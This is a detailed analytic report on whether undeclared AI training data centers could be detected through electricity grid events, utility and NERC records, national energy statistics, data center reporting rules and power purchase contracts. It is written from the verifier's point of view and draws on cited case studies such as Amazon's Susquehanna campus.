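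| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with extensive refrigeration |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Part of a group of mid-sized businesses that numbers in the millions in the United States alone |

Pilz and Heim gave only a 70% chance that the true number of data centers above 10 MW lay within their range. They published no count at 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the middle row from the other two. That row's lower end should be 335, because the number above 10 MW may be that low. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 500 data centers above 10 MW comes from the same 2023 study, so it doesn't provide independent support.

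The number has certainly grown since then, but Koopmanschap and Barten were still using the 2023 counts in 2026. The increase is easier to see in megawatts than in buildings. The Texas audit covered 461 planned projects of 25 MW or more. If 28% of them went ahead, as Wood Mackenzie forecasts nationally, Texas alone would add about 130 sites, or between a tenth and two-fifths of the number above 10 MW worldwide in 2023.

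New data centers add to the number of ordinary sites that look the same as the hidden one, but they are the easiest to rule out because their owners would declare them under an agreement. Factories, hospitals and cold stores are harder to rule out because a verifier needs a separate register for each type of site.

Searching for smaller loads greatly increases an inspector's workload. Suppose a regulator searches its utilities' files for flat loads and sets aside every customer whose load a register explains. If 20 unexplained customers remain at around 10 MW, a team that visits five sites a week needs four weeks. If 500 remain at 1 MW, it needs almost two years. If 20,000 remain at 100 kW, it needs 77 years. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the table, where each tenfold drop in size brings in a much more common kind of business.

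Dividing a customer's load by its floor area can shorten the list. A 10 MW cluster uses about 5 kW per square meter, as noted earlier. A hospital that draws 1 MW across 40,000 square meters uses 25 watts per square meter, or 1/200 as much. A regulator with both meter readings and a building register could calculate this ratio for every large customer without site visits. The ratio is less useful if the chips occupy a small part of a large building, because it then averages in all the ordinary space.

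### When data centers leave the grid together

Data centers also react to faults elsewhere on the grid. Each has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a set of batteries, that takes over within milliseconds if the voltage dips. The site's load then disappears from the grid even though the computers keep running.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, lightning protection failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line, producing six short circuits in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of load left the grid, although no utility equipment had disconnected it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the continent's grids, investigated. According to its *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, all of the lost load was data center load.

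About 1,260 MW, most of the lost load, dropped off at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first. Many sites had controls that count dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these controls switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand, so this load stayed off the grid for hours. NERC learned about the controls from discussions with the data centers' owners.

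A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230 kV line in the area. The total load served by PJM, the regional grid operator, fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The first loads to drop off the grid raised the network's voltage, and the high voltage caused more to drop off. Preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) show that the lost load came from both of northern Virginia's main data center districts and returned within 30 minutes.

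An outside observer can detect such an event but locate it only roughly. When load disappears, generators briefly produce too much power and the grid's frequency rises above 60 Hz. The rise spreads across the network as a wave, reaching different places at slightly different times. An analyst with enough sensors and accurate clocks can use those differences to estimate the area where the load dropped off, but not the building. Whisker Labs, which sells electrical fire sensors for homes, reports that its devices detected the 2026 event from thousands of miles away.

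Grid frequency also reacts too weakly to reveal one hidden cluster. It peaked at 60.047 Hz after the 2024 load loss and 60.092 Hz after the 2026 one. If it started at exactly 60 Hz both times, each 1,000 MW of lost load raised it by 0.02 to 0.03 Hz. A 44 MW cluster, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days on H100s, would raise it by about 0.001 Hz when disconnecting, much less than its ordinary drift.

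A utility has better data than frequency readings, which point only to a general area. After a fault, it can list the substations where load vanished, remove those that serve declared data centers and check what the others supply, which could locate an unknown site. But this works only if a fault happens close enough to the site, and some of the places on the list would not be hidden data centers. NERC notes that cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas facilities have dropped off other grids in similar ways, and a hospital can switch to backup power too. The way the load returns gives some indication of the backup equipment, but not of the computers behind it. A battery system typically returns the load to the grid within moments, whereas a flywheel-and-diesel system does so only when an operator switches it back.

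### What NERC asked grid companies to record

NERC issued a Level 3 alert about large computing loads on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it did so because sudden load reductions and oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers.

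The alert itself, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions. Several would give a verifier details that an ordinary customer file lacks. Grid planners should ask each computing site:

- whether it will do AI training, inference (running finished models), cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing, with percentages if it mixes them
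- how its load divides between computers and other equipment such as cooling
- how fast its load can rise and fall
- what generation it has on site.

Grid companies should also install fault recorders at these sites or get access to existing ones. They should review a site again if its owner converts it to another use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. A verifier could use that review to notice the change even if the site needs no new grid connection.

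Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the actions in it. NERC was also drafting rules that would require owners of large computing sites to register. The draft described in May covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more. By August, Wharton gave the threshold as 50 MW at 100 kV. The 55 to 73 MW site estimated earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would exceed both power thresholds, while a site for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, at 5.5 to 7.3 MW, would fall below both.

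These records can't locate a site whose owner misdescribes it to the utility, but they are more useful for confirming a suspicion. If a customer described its building as a cold store, a regulator could check that description against the building's load and, if a recorder is in place, against how the load behaves during the next fault. If an owner told the utility that a site trains AI models, but the site is missing from the declarations made under an agreement, the regulator would need no further analysis.

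### Distorted power in nearby homes

Household sensors can measure voltage distortion, a possible clue to data center load, without relying on the utility. Grid voltage should follow a smooth wave that repeats 60 times a second in North America. Equipment that draws current unevenly, including some computer power supplies, adds faster ripples called harmonics. Engineers express the total distortion as a percentage, and the usual limit for local lines is 8%.

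Bloomberg compared readings taken by about a million Whisker Labs sensors between February and October 2024 with a commercial database of data center locations. More than half of the households with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity. Data Center Dynamics reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles. These shares mean little without knowing what share of all the households are that close, because developers often build data centers near large cities.

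The county figures are better evidence. CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024) reports that 1.7% of sensors in the average county had at least one monthly distortion reading above 8%. The share was about four times that in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the state's largest group of data centers. In neighboring Prince William County it was about 6% of 1,100 sensors, nearly all within 7 miles of data centers. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest major site, distortion averaged less than 3%.

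The utilities dispute the findings. Dominion told Bloomberg that 200 monitors on its system consistently show distortion within industry standards, and that most new data centers in Virginia have their own substations and transformers, which separate them from the lines that feed homes. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which serves Chicago, objected that a sensor plugged in at home measures the home's wiring and appliances rather than the grid. It said its own data contradicted the readings but declined to show Bloomberg that data. In CBS News' *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*, ComEd complains that Whisker Labs has refused to share its method or original measurements.

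Whisker Labs answers that high readings appear at many sensors in the same neighborhood, which faulty appliances in single homes wouldn't explain. This is a reasonable argument that the cause is on the grid, but not that it is data centers. The company's chief executive, Bob Marshall, told CBS News, "We can't speak to the cause." Solar panels and electric car chargers also produce harmonics. Neither side has released the data that would settle the dispute.

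Even if Bloomberg is right, distortion would be a poor way to search for hidden data centers. A 7-mile radius covers about 150 square miles, and around 94% of the Prince William sensors never exceeded the limit despite more than 1,000 MW of data centers in the county. Bloomberg also started from a map of known data centers and looked for distortion around them. Nobody has shown that distortion can be used to find an unknown one. Nor could it confirm a suspicion about one site, since many other things can distort the power in a home.

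### Oscillations traced to data centers

Engineers at Dominion have traced rhythmic disturbances on the grid to individual data centers. They used synchrophasors, instruments at substations that measure voltage and current dozens of times a second and record the exact time of each measurement. Engineers can compare these measurements across substations to work out where a disturbance is strongest and what is causing it.

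Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) studied a voltage oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in an area with a cluster of data centers. Staff at three substations had noticed flickering. The oscillation appeared after four nearby hydroelectric generators shut down at night and faded about two hours later, after operators changed the setting of a device that regulates voltage. The researchers traced it to a data center, but they had to guess how the equipment behind the customer's meter was set up.

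The other case is closer to what a verifier would need. In July 2025, after a line outage, power on one remaining line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. The network looked close to instability. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traces the swings to one of two supply points at a 100 MW data center, whose load was rising and falling every 2.5 seconds. The load had been doing this before the outage, which pushed the whole swing onto a single line.

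A billing meter would have missed these swings, because a 15-minute reading averages 360 of them into one number. Faster meters at a site can also pick up the roughly once-a-second swings in load from AI training. However, Mishra and colleagues do not report what the computers in Virginia were doing, so their case connects the swings to a data center but not to AI.

The swings also faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation upstream, they spread over several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no response. A foreign verifier with sensors in distant homes or offices would not have detected them. A utility with instruments at nearby substations could trace such a signal to an unknown site, since the calculation doesn't require knowing what kind of customer caused it. In Virginia, the engineers had an instrument at the data center's own substation, which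 made the task easier.

The frequency at which the data center's load oscillated also changed over time. In its first summer, the load oscillated at 0.7 cycles a second, a frequency that never returned. The most common frequency over the following year was 0.2 cycles a second, and the 0.4-cycle oscillation that set off the alarms appeared only after nearly a year of operation. A verifier who searched for one known frequency would have missed the site for much of that time.

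In a report on the website of NASPI, a group of synchrophasor specialists, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) write that utilities have widely installed synchrophasor instruments to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 cycles a second, while large AI data centers may produce faster ones. They also examine recorders that capture the full shape of the electrical wave and cover a wider range of frequencies. Running these recorders continuously produces too much data to send and process easily, so the researchers discuss them as an addition to existing instruments. A verifier could more easily justify installing a recorder at the substation of a site already under suspicion than at every substation in a country.

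## Can national electricity statistics reveal an unexplained load?

A verifier who can't see individual meters may still have the country's published electricity statistics. If power plants produced more electricity than known customers and losses account for, an unidentified user consumed the rest. In a country the size of Ireland, this comparison could reveal an undeclared 100 MW data center. In the United States or China, the errors in the statistics are far larger than such a site's consumption.

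### The energy balance

Most governments publish an energy balance, a yearly account that sets the electricity a country produced and imported against what it used, exported and lost. The part that nobody can explain is the residual:

residual = generation + imports − exports − losses − all known uses

Suppose a country generates 40 TWh, imports 3 TWh, exports 1 TWh, loses 3 TWh in its lines and transformers, and records 38.1 TWh of use. The residual is 0.9 TWh. A 100 MW site that runs all year uses 0.88 TWh, so either one such site or a 2% error in the generation figure could explain the residual.

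The terms differ in quality. The errors below are rough guides for a country with modern meters.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | When it appears | Rough error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Meters at power plants; estimates for rooftop solar and some factory plants | Within hours from many grid operators; final annual figures up to a year later | Under 1% at large plants, 10% or more where statisticians estimate |
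| Imports and exports | Meters on cross-border lines | Hours to months | Under 1% |
| Losses | Network calculations, or whatever remains after the other terms | Usually with the annual figures | Often 10% or more of the losses |
| Known uses | Utility bills and surveys of large customers | Weeks for totals, up to 18 months for detail | About 1% for total sales, much more for one type of customer |

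Many statistics offices calculate losses by subtracting recorded use from supply instead of measuring them. This makes the residual zero by definition and counts any hidden load as a loss. The EIA, which compiles American energy statistics, explicitly combines losses and electricity "unaccounted for" in a single line.

The residual also includes only electricity that was not recorded as sold, so it misses a data center that is billed as a cold store. To detect one, the verifier would have to check whether the country's cold stores could plausibly use all the electricity recorded as sold to them, which requires consumption figures for each industry and some measure of its output.

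### What can absorb a hidden load

Factories with their own power plants are a large source of error because statisticians often learn about them only through surveys. Suppose a factory has a 1,000 MW plant and the statistics office assumes that it runs at 80% of capacity on average. If it really runs at 90%, it produces an extra 0.88 TWh a year, just enough for the 100 MW site. A load supplied by a factory's own plant can therefore go unnoticed even if nobody falsifies the statistics.

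Official generation figures can also leave out whole groups of producers. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported about 9,720 TWh of generation for 2025, while the National Energy Administration reported about 10,370 TWh of consumption. The generation figure covers only larger industrial companies, so it omits much of the country's small-scale solar power. The gap of 650 TWh is more than 700 times what the 100 MW site uses in a year.

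Line losses vary with the weather, the distance between power plants and customers, and how heavily the lines are loaded. In a system of China's size, a rise in the loss rate from 4.50% to 4.51% would account for the data center's consumption. Theft is even harder to measure because utilities usually infer it from unexplained losses. If customers steal 2 TWh a year, an error of less than half in the theft estimate could hide the same data center.

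Revisions can also be larger than the load. The National Energy Administration initially reported consumption of 9,852 TWh for 2024, and later reported 10,368 TWh for 2025. The 2025 figure is 5.2% higher, but the agency announced growth of 5.0%, which implies that it had raised its 2024 figure by roughly 20 TWh. A verifier who ran the residual test on the initial figure would have missed more than twenty sites' worth of electricity.

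### A 100 MW site against national totals

| Country | Electricity use in a recent year | Share taken by a 100 MW site | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4,500 TWh | 0.02% | Roughly 200 TWh of losses and unaccounted-for electricity |
| China | 10,368 TWh | 0.008% | Official balances that generally show supply and consumption as equal |
| Ireland | 33 TWh | 2.7% | Changes in ordinary use of about 0.4 TWh from year to year |

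In the United States, a 0.5% error in the 200 TWh would be larger than the site's consumption. China publishes a difference of zero, but statisticians have to adjust at least one term to make a balance that large come out even. A verifier can't tell from the published figure how large the errors were before the adjustment.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office adds up customers' meter readings without comparing the total with generation, so its series has no residual. But it reports data centers separately from other customers, so an undeclared site might be detected as an unusual rise in the other customers' use. From 2015 to 2025, the yearly change in that use ranged from a fall of 533 GWh to a rise of 688 GWh, with an average rise of about 200 GWh and a standard deviation of about 400 GWh. An undeclared 100 MW site among these customers would add 876 GWh in a year, more than any yearly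 change in that period.

A 44 MW site would add only 385 GWh a year, which is within the ordinary variation. Even the larger site might go unnoticed if its owner brought it into use over three years, adding about 290 GWh each year, or if a large factory closed at the same time.

For other countries, a simple rule is that a site stands out if it uses at least twice the typical error in the balance. The table gives the largest national consumption at which a site running all year would meet that test.

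| Typical error, as a share of national use | 10 MW site | 100 MW site | 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 TWh | 88 TWh | 880 TWh |
| 1% | 4 TWh | 44 TWh | 440 TWh |
| 2% | 2 TWh | 22 TWh | 220 TWh |
| 5% | 0.9 TWh | 9 TWh | 88 TWh |

A national electricity balance would have to be accurate to about 0.1% in the United States, and 0.04% in China, to reveal even a 1,000 MW site. Such a site may be no easier to detect in a small country with poor records than in a large one with good records, and a closed state may publish no data to check.

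### Smaller regions and shorter periods

A load makes up a larger share of a region's electricity use than of the whole country's. China's 31 provincial-level regions use an average of about 330 TWh a year each, so a 100 MW site would account for 0.3% of the average region's use. In an American state that uses about 100 TWh a year, such as Michigan or Tennessee, it would account for 0.9%. By the rule above, detecting the site would still require a balance accurate to 0.1% in the average Chinese region and 0.4% in the American state. A regional balance also needs a figure for the power that crosses each internal border, and those flows can be much larger than a country's foreign trade in electricity.

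Monthly or quarterly figures don't increase the site's share, but they help to date a change. A 100 MW site uses about 220 GWh in a quarter. Ireland's data centers together have never increased their use by more than 125 GWh from one quarter to the next, so a site that size would stand out even among declared data centers if it started up suddenly. In the CSO's quarterly figures, households use much more electricity in winter, whereas data centers' use tends to rise from quarter to quarter regardless of the season. A verifier can look for similar non-seasonal growth in a sector where nobody has announced a new factory.

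Hourly figures also show how load differs between day and night. In a region with an average load of 5,000 MW that falls to 3,000 MW at night, a 100 MW data center makes up 2% of the average load but 3.3% of the night load. If a model based on temperature and the calendar predicts the night load with a typical error of 75 MW, one night's reading can hardly reveal the data center. Averaging over 100 nights reduces the error to 7.5 MW if the errors on different nights are independent.

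Errors in a model of electricity demand are rarely random. If the model underestimates how many homes have switched to electric heating, it will predict too little demand every cold night. A new paper mill would also raise the night load, just as a data center does. Many American and European grid operators publish hourly demand. China reports national consumption every month but publishes no comparable hourly series for its provinces.

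### How uncertain is the use of known data centers?

The residual test also needs a figure for declared data centers, which is hard to get. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 large sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. The sites belonged to big cloud companies or to firms that rent space to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the researchers began with 675 candidates from a commercial database and confirmed 403 with satellite images and maps of building footprints.

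They had no meter readings. They multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average level of use:

annual electricity = capacity × 8,760 hours × average use

The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW and a total capacity of about 16,100 MW. At 58% average use, which the researchers consider most likely, they would have consumed 82 TWh, or about 1.8% of American electricity. They would have consumed 68 TWh at 48% use and 99 TWh at 70%.

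The 31 TWh between the lowest and highest results equals about 3.5 GW running all year, or 35 sites of 100 MW. All of that uncertainty comes from one assumption about buildings whose locations and capacities the researchers already had. Errors in the capacities would widen the range. The Vanguard USA's *Study* adds that the research doesn't cover power plants built at the sites.

The list is also missing sites. Guidi and colleagues use International Energy Agency figures to infer that all large American data centers of this kind consumed about 120 TWh in 2024. The 403 sites in their sample would account for 56–82% of that, leaving 21 to 52 TWh unexplained. Most of this remainder presumably comes from ordinary data centers that the database missed or from errors in the two estimates. A verifier who treated it as suspicious would be investigating an artifact of the method.

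Researchers can count equipment instead of buildings. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, combine data on planned equipment purchases with models of how much power each device and its cooling need. They expect data centers to use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. Growth this fast and uncertain could make a hidden load harder to detect. Their method would also miss chips that a violator bought outside the recorded market.

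### Official counts of data centers

Ireland has the clearest official figures. According to its Central Statistics Office (CSO), data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. The CSO published the 2025 figure on July 7, 2026, about six months after the year ended.

The utility records behind this series don't classify data centers separately. The CSO's staff search them for the names of known operators, read industry reports, and work out what business each high-consumption customer is in. A verifier would do much the same, which is practical in a small country because it has few large customers. Large energy users consumed 10,812 GWh in 2025. If all the data centers belonged to that group, the other large users consumed only about 3,150 GWh, and a hidden 100 MW site would account for more than a quarter of that.

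American statistics are at a much earlier stage. In March 2026, the EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. By late November, it had apparently published no results.

On November 27, the EIA proposed a national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes an annual form for every data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW, with about 1,400 responses expected. The first survey, in 2027, would cover the previous year. The notice does not specify whether responses would be mandatory. Epoch AI estimates that all computing equipment needs 1.22 kW per H100, so the threshold corresponds to about 820 chips. The survey would therefore cover a site built to complete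 a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 100 days, but not one built to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the same time.

The Taiwanese news article *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities. The utilities' lists could then provide a check on what data center owners report, and a site on a utility's list but missing from the owners' survey would be an obvious place to start looking for hidden compute.

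The European Union already requires data centers to report, with a lower threshold. According to the industry association EUDCA, operators of data centers with more than 500 kW of installed computing power, enough for about 410 H100s, must report on the previous year by May 15. The European Commission runs the database and publishes aggregated results.

Only about 770 data centers, or 36% of those the rules covered, reported in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The number covered, just over 2,000, is an estimate, so the Commission can't list the sites that failed to report.

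Later Dutch figures are better but still incomplete. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 Dutch data centers that reported in 2025, up from 80 a year earlier, while three estimates of the national total range from 184 to 289. Some of the missing sites may be below the reporting threshold. But 27% of the data centers that reported gave no figures for their energy use, and these account for 48% of the reported floor space.

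China's monthly electricity statistics have a category for information transmission, software and information technology services, whose electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. The category combines data centers with telephone networks and software companies. If a manufacturer or military organization owned a data center, the data center's electricity use might appear under another category or not appear in the published breakdown at all.

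### Should reporting be mandatory?

When a survey is voluntary, a verifier cannot tell whether a site missing from the results refused to answer or does not exist. According to KEDT, nearly all projects in Texas answered a state audit but few agreed to publication, and regulators will not release a list of those that withheld their answers. If the law required reporting, failing to report would itself be an offense, so a regulator could act against an unreported site before establishing what its chips were doing.

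American supporters of mandatory reporting are mostly concerned with electricity supply. A letter published by Senator Warren's office asks the EIA to require annual reports of hourly, annual and peak consumption, partly to check whether technology companies keep their promises to pay for new power supplies. Of these figures, hourly consumption would be the most useful to a verifier. *Information is Power* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, notes that Congress created the EIA's predecessor in 1976, during energy shortages, and argues that rising demand and an unstable grid now justify more disclosure.

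Companies object to the intrusion. Reuters reporter Laila Kearney writes that the EIA used emergency powers in 2024 to begin a survey of cryptocurrency mines, then halted it after two mining companies sued and called it rushed and invasive. Cost is a weaker objection, since the EIA estimates that its proposed data center survey would cost respondents $1.16 million in total, or about $830 each, which is trivial for a business with at least a megawatt of computers.

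Confidentiality is a more serious problem for a verifier. The EIA would publish only aggregate results, under a 2018 law that restricts individual answers to statistical uses. Companies are more likely to answer honestly if nobody can use their answers against them, but confidentiality would also stop the EIA from giving an inspector a list of addresses. An AI agreement would need a separate reporting duty or a change in the law.

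Even complete reporting would not make the residual test work in a large country. Meter readings from all 403 sites that Guidi and colleagues studied would remove the 31 TWh of uncertainty in their estimate, but the US electricity balance would still contain roughly 200 TWh of losses and unaccounted-for electricity. Mandatory reports are more useful as a register of declared sites, which a verifier can compare with utility records address by address.

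### Checking a state that may falsify its accounts

The best-known attempt to test a government's figures against physical evidence is research on Chinese statistics. In 2001 the economist Thomas Rawski pointed out that China had reported that its economy grew 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its energy use fell 12.8%. He concluded that officials had exaggerated growth. Chinese statisticians later raised their coal figures for those years, so at least part of the mismatch came from the energy data he had used as a check.

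Akimoto and colleagues (2006) had found a hint of the error when they compared China's energy statistics with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that forms when fuel burns. The pollution had grown faster than the national energy figures implied. Coal statistics remained unreliable for years afterward. Guan and colleagues (2012) calculated China's 2010 carbon dioxide emissions from two sets of official energy data, one national and one provincial, and the results differed by 1.4 billion tonnes. In 2015 the government revised its coal figures again, adding about 600 million tonnes for 2012 alone.

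Supplying a 100 MW data center for a year would take around 400,000 tonnes of coal. The 2015 revision was 1,500 times that amount. Fuel statistics can therefore expose a serious misstatement about a country's whole power sector, but they can't reveal a single data center within a sector that size.

Measuring emissions at a particular power plant gives a narrower check. Nassar and colleagues (2017) used a satellite to estimate the carbon dioxide from several large American coal plants, and their results came within 1–17% of the reported daily values. At a 1,000 MW plant, a 10% error is 100 MW, the full load of the hidden site. The satellite passes over only occasionally, and clouds can block its view. The method could reveal that a large plant was running at full power after a state claimed it was closed.

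Converting emissions into electricity requires knowing the fuel and the plant's efficiency. Guidi and colleagues first attributed about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to their 82 TWh, but the published version gives 25.7 million tonnes for the same electricity. They used regional averages rather than measurements of individual plants, but the size of the correction suggests that inferring electricity use from emissions could also produce large errors.

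Satellite images of night lights can help estimate economic output, but they are nearly useless for finding a data center, which needs little outdoor lighting however much power it draws. Martínez (2022) compared such images with official growth figures and estimated that authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A verifier could use the images to estimate how much electricity a region's homes and shops should need, then try to account for the rest of the region's supply. This estimate would be far too rough to isolate a 100 MW load, since a town can look darker just because it replaced its street lamps.

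Officials in these studies mostly had reason to exaggerate output, and researchers trusted electricity figures partly because fewer careers depended on them. An AI agreement that used electricity statistics to check compliance would give governments a new reason to falsify them. Hiding one site would also take only a tiny change. Recording 0.88 TWh under a different industry would not change the national total, and no satellite measurement of the whole economy would reveal the change.

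Trade records are harder for one government to control because the other country keeps its own. Both ends of a cross-border power line have meters, and exporters record the coal, gas and transformers they sell. For a small state that imports most of its energy, a verifier could rebuild much of the supply side of the energy balance from its neighbors' figures. If those neighbors recorded 5 TWh of electricity sales and the state reported importing only 4 TWh, the missing terawatt-hour would be a little more than a 100 MW data center uses in a year.

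## What do power purchase deals and company energy reports reveal?

A company that needs a lot of electricity usually arranges its supply years ahead, and many large companies publish how much they use. These records cover one company at a time, so a 100 MW site that is too small to notice in the US electricity balance can be a noticeable share of its owner's total. However, most supply contracts identify the power plant rather than the building that uses the power, and the companies that publish the most are ones a verifier already knows about.

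### Five ways to buy power

Under a physical power purchase agreement (PPA), the buyer receives a power plant's output at an agreed point on the grid, often near the plant, and the grid supplies the buyer's sites wherever they are. In September 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, for 20 years so that its owner could reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The announcement gave the plant, the quantity and a planned restart date but did not identify a data center, because Microsoft bought the power to match its use across the PJM grid region, which covers all or part of 13 states.

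Under a financial PPA, the buyer receives no electricity from the plant, and its data centers still get their power from the local utility. Suppose the two sides agree on $50 per MWh. The plant sells its output on the local market, and if the market price is $40, the buyer pays the plant the $10 difference. If the price is $65, the plant pays the buyer $15.

A direct line connects a data center to a power plant without using the public grid. FERC (2025) uses PJM's term for this, co-located load, and notes that such arrangements are becoming more common in PJM. A large customer can also negotiate a special contract with its utility or buy renewable certificates, each representing 1 MWh that a renewable plant has generated.

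| Arrangement | Does it fix where the power is used? | Quantity | Date | Where an outsider might find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PPA | Usually not; it names the plant and a delivery point | Megawatts or a share of output | Start and length | Company announcements; some sellers' reports to FERC |
| Financial PPA | No | Megawatts or a share of output | Start and length | Company announcements and accounts |
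| Direct line | Yes, at or near the plant | Maximum load | Start of the connection | Grid connection agreements, local permits |
| Utility special contract | Yes, at the customer's site | Maximum load, often a minimum payment | Start and length | State utility commission, often with details removed |
| Renewable certificate | No | 1 MWh each | When the plant generated the power | Certificate registries, company reports |

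American companies that sell wholesale power report their contracts, including the buyers' names, to FERC every quarter. These reports don't cover retail sales (sales to the final user), so a contract between a power company and a data center may not appear in them.

A special contract is the most informative of the five for a verifier who can read all of it. However, Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* describes special tariffs and power purchase agreements as lacking transparency and possibly shifting costs onto other customers. In 2024, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulators to approve about 2,260 MW of new gas-fired plants, mainly to serve a data center whose owner was listed in the application as Laidley LLC. Meta announced that December that the project was its own, but the application had already made the location and scale public.

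### From contract to load

Contracts usually state a plant's maximum output, which a verifier has to convert into an average. Capacity factor is a plant's average output divided by its maximum. A 100 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% produces:

100 MW × 0.25 × 8,760 hours = 219,000 MWh, or 219 GWh a year

Over a year, a 100 MW contract with a solar farm that averages 25% of capacity supplies enough electricity for 25 MW of continuous use. A 100 MW contract with a nuclear plant that runs at 90% of capacity would cover 90 MW. To match the 44 MW load of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s, a company would need 176 MW of solar or 49 MW of nuclear.

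The match holds only for the annual total. The solar farm may produce 100 MW at noon on a sunny day, four times what a 25 MW data center needs, but it produces nothing at night. The data center then draws its power from the grid, yet its owner can still report that renewable power covered 100% of its use for the year.

The power plant under contract can also be far from the data center. Guidi and colleagues assigned each of the 403 American sites in their study the average mix of power plants on its regional grid. By that method, 54% of the sites' electricity came from fossil fuels, even though some of the largest operators are among the biggest private buyers of renewable energy. The assumption is crude, but the result shows that a list of wind and solar contracts is weak evidence of what power reaches a building.

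Companies sign power purchase agreements (PPAs) before they have built the sites that will use the power, and they may buy electricity for offices, warehouses or older data centers. A verifier who added up a company's PPAs could therefore get a figure well above or below its actual load. A sudden series of PPAs in one region is still worth investigating, particularly if the company has declared no new sites there.

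### Amazon at Susquehanna

Amazon's data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania has an unusually full public record. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes the filings about connecting data centers directly to the plant, whose main owner is Talen Energy. World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* (2024) covers the sale of the campus. Talen Energy's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, reports the larger contract that followed.

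| Date | New public information | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PJM files an agreement to study large data center loads on the plant's side of the meter | Somebody plans data centers beside the plant |
| February 2023 | A revised connection agreement allows up to 150 MW behind each of the two reactors | The site can draw at most 300 MW |
| February 2024 | A filing cuts one reactor's rights to supply capacity to the grid by 148 MW | A load of roughly that size is connected or expected soon |
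| March 2024 | Talen sells the campus to Amazon, which plans 960 MW | The owner and the intended size |
| June 2024 | PJM asks FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW | The owner wants more than 300 MW, and going above 480 MW would require grid upgrades |
| June 2025 | Talen agrees to supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042, to the campus or other sites in Pennsylvania | Amazon's plans for the state, but not the load at one site |
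| Late 2025 | Talen tells investors that the campus "has been electrified" | Amazon's new buildings can draw power |

The campus's location was public almost three years before the buyer's name was. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS acquires Talen's nuclear data center campus in Pennsylvania* reports that Talen's March 2024 announcement said only that it had sold the campus to a "major cloud service provider". Talen named Amazon in its presentation to investors. World Nuclear News reports that Amazon's minimum power purchases would rise in steps of 120 MW from 2025, which gave outsiders a rough idea of how fast Amazon expected to build.

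Not all of the load was Amazon's. According to World Nuclear News, 200 MW of the campus's electrical capacity was associated with Nautilus, a cryptocurrency mine in which Talen kept a 75% stake. The 148 MW in the February 2024 filing could therefore have been for the mine, data centers or both, so attributing it all to AI chips would have been a guess. Talen's 2025 agreement with Amazon ended the Nautilus lease, which removed this uncertainty for later years.

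Much of the record exists because the deal departed from standard terms. According to FERC, a grid operator must file any plant connection agreement that departs from those terms and justify each departure. A direct line on standard terms would therefore leave fewer records. PJM's 2024 request contained many departures, including rules about backup power when a reactor shuts down. FERC rejected it that November because PJM had not shown that the departures were necessary. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025) describes a second rejection in April 2025, in which FERC clarified that others could still file special agreements of this kind.

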